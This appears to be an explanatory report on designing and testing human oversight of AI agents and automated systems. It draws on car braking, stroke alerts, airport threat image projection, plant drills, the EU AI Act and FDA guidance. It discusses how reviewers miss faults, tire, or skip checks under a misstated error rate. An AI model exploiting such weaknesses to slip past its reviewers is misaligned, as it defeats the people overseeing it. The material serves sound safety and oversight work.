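| | The action can wait | The action cannot wait |
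|---|---|---|
| People can undo most of the harm | Act at once and review later | Act at once and review later |
| People cannot undo most of the harm | Require approval, or use a veto window if failing to act would be worse | Forbid it, unless the benefit exceeds the expected harm |

Some guidance takes into account whether an action can be reversed but not how urgent it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions always need approval. This suits its examples of deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, which can usually wait, but it would be bad advice for giving an emergency drug. Similarly, Mozannar and colleagues instruct the model that checks Magentic-UI's actions to require approval whenever it is unsure. That is reasonable for an assistant that fills in web forms, because a delay does its users little harm.

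*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in software security, considers how severe the harm would be, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the action. It measures urgency by dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is less than one, nobody can approve the action in time, so the organisation must either let the machine act within set limits or not automate the action.

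Weighing costs against benefits should not always settle whether an agent acts. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes agents that choose between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting by comparing expected benefits with costs such as interruption and undoing mistakes. But if an agent doesn't know whether it has permission for an action that affects the outside world, it may only ask, however favourable the calculation.

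### When waiting for a person is the hazard

When a car is about to hit the one in front, waiting for the driver's approval to brake can do more harm than asking could prevent. *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2023), describes the usual design, in which the car warns the driver and then brakes automatically if the driver does not respond in time. The warning gives the driver a chance to act first, but the car does not need the driver's consent to brake.

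Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, used US police reports to compare crashes in cars with and without these systems. Compared with cars that had neither a warning nor automatic braking, cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 16% less often, and cars with both did so 49% less often. Out of 100 such crashes, a warning alone would leave 84 and the combination would leave 51. The difference of 33 crashes is a rough measure of the additional harm from relying on the driver to brake, because the groups of cars and drivers may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

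Later data support the benefit of automatic braking. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government, also found a 49% reduction, and a 55% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries. The reduction rose from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology. But the version that brakes for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%. Acting without waiting for the driver is evidently much less effective in some situations than in others.

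False stops are harder to detect in these studies, although a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Aukema and colleagues had no reliable mileage data, so they estimated how much each group drove from the number of its cars hit from behind. If unnecessary braking caused some of those crashes, the method would count them as extra driving and overstate the benefit. The distortion is probably small, because NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports a 50% reduction from an analysis with actual mileage, compared with 48% from the crash-based method.

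Trucks are a counterexample, since warnings were associated with a larger reduction in crashes than automatic braking was. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) examined 62 trucking companies and found 22% fewer crashes of all kinds for trucks with a warning and 12% fewer for trucks with automatic braking. For crashes in which the truck hit the vehicle ahead, the reductions were 44% and 41%, according to WGVU News' *Study electronics could stop 40 big truck rear crashes*. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings, or the companies that bought warning systems may have differed in other ways from those that bought automatic braking.

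The US regulator issued a rule in 2024 that would set performance requirements for automatic braking in new cars from September 2029. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), litigation and a government freeze had made the rule's future uncertain by April 2026.

Strokes are also urgent, but the AI system only raises the alarm, and doctors still choose the treatment. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors may be able to remove it in a procedure called thrombectomy. A ten-minute delay shortens the patient's disability-free life by about 40 days and reduces the treatment's economic value by about $10,000, according to Endovascular Today's *Delays to Thrombectomy for Stroke Shown to Reduce Quality of Life*.

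*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of AI alerts at four Houston-area hospitals. The software examined each brain scan and alerted the stroke team by phone, usually before a radiologist had read it. The team could prepare while doctors checked the finding. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from about 100 minutes by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

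The hospitals could instead have held each alert until a radiologist confirmed it. Suppose this took ten minutes and one alert in ten was genuine. The delay would cost about $1,000 per alert on average, so sending alerts immediately would be better unless each false alert wasted more than about $1,100 of staff time. The trial did not measure the staff time spent on false alerts, because it included only patients who had the procedure.

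The trial found no clear difference in disability after 90 days, but it was probably too small to detect the effect of 11 minutes. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, which the researchers could not readily explain. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) reports on 970 patients in Sweden before and after hospitals introduced similar software. The adjusted median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 to 35 minutes, mainly because smaller hospitals became faster. Patients' outcomes did not clearly differ in that study either.

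In England, the software may also have helped more patients get the procedure. In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues found that the share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at hospitals that adopted the software. It also rose at other hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%, so other improvements probably explain part of the increase. But alerts do not always save time. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* cites a study in which AI alerts for bleeding in the brain did not speed up radiologists' work.

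### Rare disasters

Nobody can measure *p*, the probability that an action is harmful, well when the action almost never goes wrong. Suppose an agent's mistake could cost a billion, and a check that catches 60% of such mistakes costs 17 per action. If one action in a million is harmful, the check prevents an average of 600 in harm per action, far more than it costs. If one in 100 million is harmful, it prevents only 6, which is less than it costs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million actions without a harmful one. At 1,000 actions a day, that would take more than eight years, and the company would probably have replaced the AI model by then.

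A wrong estimate of the error rate can lead a reviewer not to check at all. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with AI models that reviewed AI drafts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if the stated error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewers almost always checked either everything or nothing, switching near that rate. If someone told one of them that the rate was 3% when it was really 6%, it would probably check nothing.

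People may also disagree about which actions are harmful. Turan asked an AI model to label the same 125 actions from the perspective of three different kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A company's estimate of *p* would depend heavily on which reviewer it trusted.

Even if everyone agrees on *p*, comparing average costs can miss a risk that a company could not survive. Suppose one order in two million would cause a loss of 10 million, which averages 5 per order. An operating limit that prevents the loss costs 10 per order, so on average it costs more than it saves. But a company that places 10,000 orders a year without the limit has about a 5% chance of the loss within ten years. If that loss would bankrupt the company, paying for the limit is sensible.

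For rare disasters, reducing the possible harm (*H*) is usually more practical than estimating its probability (*p*). A cap on payment size limits the loss even if no one knows how often the agent makes mistakes, whereas a reviewer who catches 60% of disasters still lets the rest through. If no limit can reduce the possible loss to a tolerable level, the agent should not have access to the action.

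### Who waits and who is hurt

The rule adds up everyone's costs, but the organisation that chooses the check may bear only some of them. Suppose a company bears the full cost of 17 for each routine order it checks, but only 5% of the harm from a bad one. The check then saves the company only 6, which is less than the 17 it costs. The company therefore has a financial reason to drop it, even though the check produces a net gain of 103 for everyone combined.

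An organisation can also check too much. A hospital that fears lawsuits over harmful orders, but not over late ones, may count the delay to an urgent order as a loss of 5 instead of 200. It will then adopt a check that loses 92 per order, and the patients who wait will bear most of that loss. Strom's nearly hard stop also protected some patients by delaying treatment for others.

One remedy is to make the organisation that chooses the check pay both for harm the check fails to stop and for needless delays. UK banks are in a similar position because they bear some of the cost of both fraud and payment holds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs. If that party also had to pay for the reversal, it would have a reason to prefer actions it could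 undo.

Some questions of fairness remain even with compensation. Under the rule, a delay that costs 20,000 customers 5 each is as bad as an injury valued at 100,000 to one person. People may reasonably reject that trade, even if the total is correct.

### Is the hurry real?

A company that wants to skip a check usually also estimates *D*, and may present a commercial preference for speed as a necessity. A useful test is to ask what gets worse during the wait, and for whom. During a stroke, brain tissue dies. In one of Ghanem's examples, an attacker can copy more data while a hacked computer stays connected. If a marketing email goes out an hour late, usually nobody is harmed.

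Some deadlines that look fixed can also be changed, as when the UK government extended the one for suspicious payments. Competition can make a delay expensive for a single company. If one online shop holds orders for an hour, for example, customers may go to a faster one. A rule that applies to the whole industry can remove much of this cost, because customers then have no faster shop to choose.

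Still, convenience is worth something, and a short delay for millions of people adds up. A designer can include the lost convenience in *D* at roughly what customers would pay to avoid the wait, and few commercial actions would then look like emergencies.

### Designs that reduce the conflict

The check on urgent orders loses money because the orders wait for it, so one solution is to start the check earlier. If the pharmacist reviews the AI's proposed order while a nurse prepares the drug, and finishes first, the check adds no delay. It then gains about 108 per order instead of losing 92. Stroke alerts save time similarly, by letting the team prepare while doctors confirm the finding.

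An accountable person can also decide in advance which kinds of action the machine may take at speed, and within what limits. Ghanem calls this an "action envelope". The organisation must be able to reverse these actions quickly enough to tolerate a mistake, and people review a sample of them afterwards. For example, security software could block a suspicious source of login attempts if the block expires automatically. It could disconnect a live server only if staff have already tested a way to restore it automatically. The machine may not take any action outside the envelope without approval, even when there is no time to get it.

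Ghanem argues for this design but has not tested it. Approving actions in advance lets a person decide without time pressure, but also without seeing the particular case. Broad rules set in advance gave the weakest protection in Yan's experiment. An envelope should therefore be narrow and have an expiry date, so that someone has to reconsider it when circumstances change. In Ghanem's design, only a person can change the envelope.

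Sometimes a small, reversible first step allows time for a check. In the Swedish region that Karlsson and colleagues studied, an ambulance that brings a stroke patient to a smaller hospital waits there for 20 minutes in case the patient needs a transfer for thrombectomy. If the scan shows that no transfer is needed, the region has lost only 20 minutes of ambulance time. A staged software release works similarly, especially if the software automatically reverses a failed update.

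For an urgent course of antibiotics, the hospital could release the first dose immediately and hold the rest until the pharmacist approves the order. If the first dose avoids 90% of the cost of delay and carries 5% of the possible harm, checking the remaining doses gains about 82 per order. The software would have to check for allergies before releasing the first dose, because that dose could do most of the harm to an allergic patient.

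## Testing whether people can in fact intervene

The calculations for the hospital assumed that the pharmacist catches 60% of harmful orders, and those for the infusion pump assumed that the nurse thinks for a median of 60 seconds. A real hospital would have to measure both. Waiting for real errors would take too long if they are rare, and any that staff missed could hurt a patient. Testers can instead plant harmless faults, then record who notices them and how long it takes to stop them.

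### Planted threats at airports

Airport security has an established model for this, called threat image projection. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the image again without the fictional item, because the bag could also contain a real threat. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 in relation to radar operators and industrial inspectors.

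Planted threats also help screeners stay alert. People are less likely to spot a target that rarely appears, and almost no passenger carries a bomb. Airports typically add fictional threats to 1–4% of bags.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screeners' performance on planted images of threats predicts how well they find real ones. The study analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of these. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

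Planted images therefore help tell better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. Screeners detected a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of planted images looked unrealistic.

Scores on planted images also rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise particular images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Similarly, if a company tested its reviewers by repeatedly planting a command to delete the same database, they would soon learn to spot that command.

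### What to measure

A catch rate alone can hide stops that come too late. Suppose a hospital plants 40 wrong infusion rates in a realistic simulation, along with 500 safe rate changes, and gets these invented results:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Faults stopped, out of all planted faults | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Time to an effective stop | From the start of the fault until the stop takes effect | Median 170 s |
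| Stops in time | Stops that took effect before the point of no return, out of all stops | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| False stops | Safe changes stopped, out of all safe changes | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| Decline over a session | Catch rate in the first half compared with the second | 18 of 20, then 16 of 20 |

The nurses stopped 85% of the faults but prevented the harm in only 28 of 40 cases (70%). The 70% figure is the one to use when deciding whether the nurse counts as a safeguard.

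Response time has to be measured from the start of the fault, not from the alarm. The median should cover all 40 faults, with the six misses counted as slower than any stop. Otherwise a ward could improve its median by missing the difficult faults.

Testers need to measure false stops because a nurse who stopped every change would have a perfect catch rate. They should also record the reason for each stop. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate because the airport's system only counted rejected bags, many of which broke another rule, such as the limit on liquids.

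Testers should plant faults both early and late in each person's session to measure any decline in detection. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which screeners under high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate first dropped by 2%, then fell increasingly fast. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time.

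The drop from 18 to 16 catches in the table could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need about 200 planted faults in each half of the session to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%.

### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 planted faults. If their true miss rate is *m*, and each fault is an independent test, the chance of this perfect result is:

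*P*(no misses in 30) = (1 − *m*)³⁰

A miss rate of 9.5% would produce a perfect result 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 10%. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, putting the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a miss. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the hospital needs to test about 300 faults without a miss. If reviewers miss one, it needs to test about 470 in total.

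These limits apply only when the faults, staff and workload are similar to those in the test. Testing 30 versions of one obvious dosing error shows little about whether staff would catch subtle errors. If the best nurse on the ward reviews all 30 faults, the results show little about how other nurses would perform.

The number of planted errors needed also depends on the decision. Suppose the pharmacist catches 18 of 30. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%, far above the 8.5% at which checking routine orders breaks even, so 30 errors are enough to justify that check. They are too few to decide whether to give the pharmacist the extra 160 orders a day, because the catch rate after that change must be at least 52%, and the interval includes lower rates. With the same observed rate of 60%, the hospital would need about 145 planted errors for the whole interval to lie above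 52%.

Judging one person takes more data than judging a team. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, meaning the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability instead of luck. If *r* is the reliability of a test, then the reliability of a test *k* times as long is:

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first six months of data from Buser and colleagues, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, if a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images. If the same numbers applied to reviewing AI agents, the score of a reviewer who sees three planted requests a day would take 31 working days to reach a reliability of 0.7 and 119 to reach 0.9.

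### Drills and timed takeovers

An X-ray test mostly covers noticing and deciding. To test whether a nurse can also stop the pump in time, the hospital has to include the walk to the bed, the locked controls and the AI that may set the wrong rate again. It could do this with a mannequin in a spare bed, connected to a real pump and a simulated monitor:

1. Testers assign the bed to a nurse on an ordinary shift, along with that nurse's usual patients. A second nurse stands by to cover those patients.
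2. At a random time, the AI sets a wrong rate. Nobody announces it.
3. The simulated blood pressure falls as a real patient's would, and the usual alarm sounds.
4. Testers record when the nurse first responds, identifies the pump, stops it and disconnects the AI.
5. The test ends when the simulated drug effect is back within safe limits, or at the point of no return.

Timing each step separately shows what to fix. If a nurse reaches the pump after 100 seconds but needs another 90 to find out how to disconnect the AI, a louder alarm won't help much.

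Tests should involve whoever is on duty, including at night. US nuclear regulators ask for a randomly selected crew with minimum staffing. In the chemical-plant drills that Bridges and colleagues describe, supervisors tested randomly chosen operators on every shift, usually with little warning. Staff resisted the drills at first but came to value them.

A company can test the refund agent in a copy of the payment system that sends no money. It makes one sub-agent start overpaying while the manager is doing other work, perhaps with only a phone. It then measures how long it takes until no sub-agent can send another refund and the queue is empty, which may be well after the manager presses "stop".

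### When the test itself causes problems

Planting faults changes the reviewer behaviour that the test measures. Reviewers who see one fault in every 30 requests expect more faults and may look harder for them. A hospital that tests for one month, gets a good result and then stops planting faults should expect the catch rate to fall. Continuing to plant faults at a low rate keeps the test closer to normal work and preserves any improvement in reviewers' attention.

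Staff may also come to assume that every fault is a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fictional threats may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it added nothing to the image. They recommend adding frequent covert tests with real items. Similarly, a nurse who learns that an alarm was not a drill must treat it as real, and staff should respond to any alarm before asking whether it is a drill.

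Rewards and penalties, which some airports link to screeners' scores, can distort the results further. If a company rewarded only the catch rate, its reviewers could score well by refusing anything unusual, so their score should include false stops. Staff should know that tests happen, as the airport's screeners did, but not when they will happen.

Testing approval prompts takes little of a reviewer's time. Three planted requests a day, at about half a minute each, add about 90 seconds. Drills take more resources, as the process industry has found, and a ward needs extra staff to run them safely.

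The most serious objection is that a planted fault could become a real one. If a pharmacist approves a fake overdose and the software sends it to a pump, the test has created the harm it was meant to prevent. Several safeguards reduce this danger:

- The planted request has no connection to the tool that would carry it out, so approving it does nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.
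- The pump or payment system separately rejects anything with a hidden test label, in case the first protection fails.
- The software reveals the test as soon as the reviewer responds, and deletes the fake order from the patient's record.
- A named person who knows about the test can cancel it at once if a real emergency begins.

A correct response to a test can also do damage. A manager who spots a planted refund error might shut down the live payment system and delay hundreds of genuine refunds. Tests of drastic actions should therefore run in a simulator or a separate copy of the system. The reviewer must also go back and check the genuine request that the planted one replaced, just as a screener re-examines the bag.

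### Keeping a human response credited as a safeguard

Chemical plants that rely on an operator's response have to keep showing that it works. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* tells British inspectors to expect more documentation, training, maintenance and testing for alarms that help prevent major accidents than for ordinary ones. Bridges and colleagues add that a site must keep a record of drills showing that workers can complete each response in time. Auditors check the training, procedures and data after the first year, and then typically every five years.

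Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, suggests that a site may need one drill per operator per alarm per year. Operators often have no time to look up the procedure, so the response has to become second nature. After a year or two, the site may switch to validating the response another way, such as by expert judgment. This saves time but would miss a gradual loss of skill.

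At a plant with 20 operators and 50 critical alarms, drilling every operator on every alarm once a year would mean 1,000 sessions, or 250 hours at 15 minutes each. The companies that ran the drills think testing perhaps 5% to 10% of these combinations is enough if similarly qualified people perform similar actions. That would take 25 hours or less.

Sampling works only if it is reasonable to combine results from different alarms. Together, the 98 drills without a failure give an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. Doubling that to allow for stress gives 6%, still below the 10% allowed under the industry's usual credit. But an operator who can restore a flow of acid may not know what to do about a hot compressor. The combined figure also doesn't measure whether operators would have noticed the alarms.

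Bridges and colleagues also offer a formula for estimating how practice affects reliability. They start with an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiply it by a practice factor:

practice factor = (250 / *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* / 1000)²

Here *n* is the number of times a year that each operator practises the response, including real alarms. They then multiply the failure rate by factors for working conditions. High stress doubles it, and so does slight fatigue, which they consider normal in the industry. With both, an operator who practises once a year would fail about 9% of the time, and one who practises every two years about 13%, which is too often for the response to qualify as a safeguard. The constants are the consultants' own estimates, so the exact cut-off is less reliable than the principle that skills fade without practice.

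Yearly drills may be too infrequent for an AI system. A new model can make different mistakes, and a redesigned prompt can hide information that reviewers relied on. A company should repeat the test after any such change before relying on the old catch rate.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

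- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 covers most of the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it, and its safe state corresponds to a fallback mode, but it sets no catch rate and no time limit for a stop. For remote biometric identification, it also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Testers could plant false matches to measure how often both people wrongly confirm them.

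The European Commission's *Article 9*, a separate part of the Act, comes closer to requiring measurement. Developers must test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the tests must ensure compliance with the group of requirements that includes Article 14. A regulator could reasonably read this as a duty to measure oversight, but the Act does not say which measure or threshold to use, so a developer might test only whether the stop button halts the system. Testing in real-world conditions is optional, and the hospital's own nurses are usually not there to take part before release.

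*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) anticipates methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Only an experiment can show whether people press a stop button in time, since a checklist can just confirm that the button exists. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, which the German standards institute (DIN) lists as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Public comment on the draft closed on 7 October 2026.

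The EU has also postponed these duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

### FDA's treatment of time-critical decisions

US law exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) takes the position that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion and therefore remains a device under FDA oversight. The agency reasons that a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the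 recommendations", and that urgency increases automation bias.

FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the January revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. But one change affects urgent decisions. The agency used to consider urgency under both the third and fourth criteria and now considers it only under the fourth, as FDA staff explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall in March.

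The move matters because FDA has relaxed its enforcement of the third criterion. It does not intend to regulate software that fails only because it gives a single recommendation when just one option is clinically appropriate. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for this exception, because it also fails the fourth criterion. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may escape regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours does not. FDA's idea of urgency evidently extends well beyond decisions that must be made within minutes.

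Neither the AI Act nor this FDA guidance explicitly requires measured proof that a person can intervene in time. FDA infers from the urgency of a decision that independent review is unlikely, and does not ask anyone to time the review. The guidance, which is not binding, mentions only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to show that clinicians can review a recommendation. It does not set out what evidence FDA requires once software counts as a device. FDA's separate guidance on closed-loop devices recommends testing whether users can take over, but a hospital that wants to know how its own staff perform on a busy night will have to test them itself.
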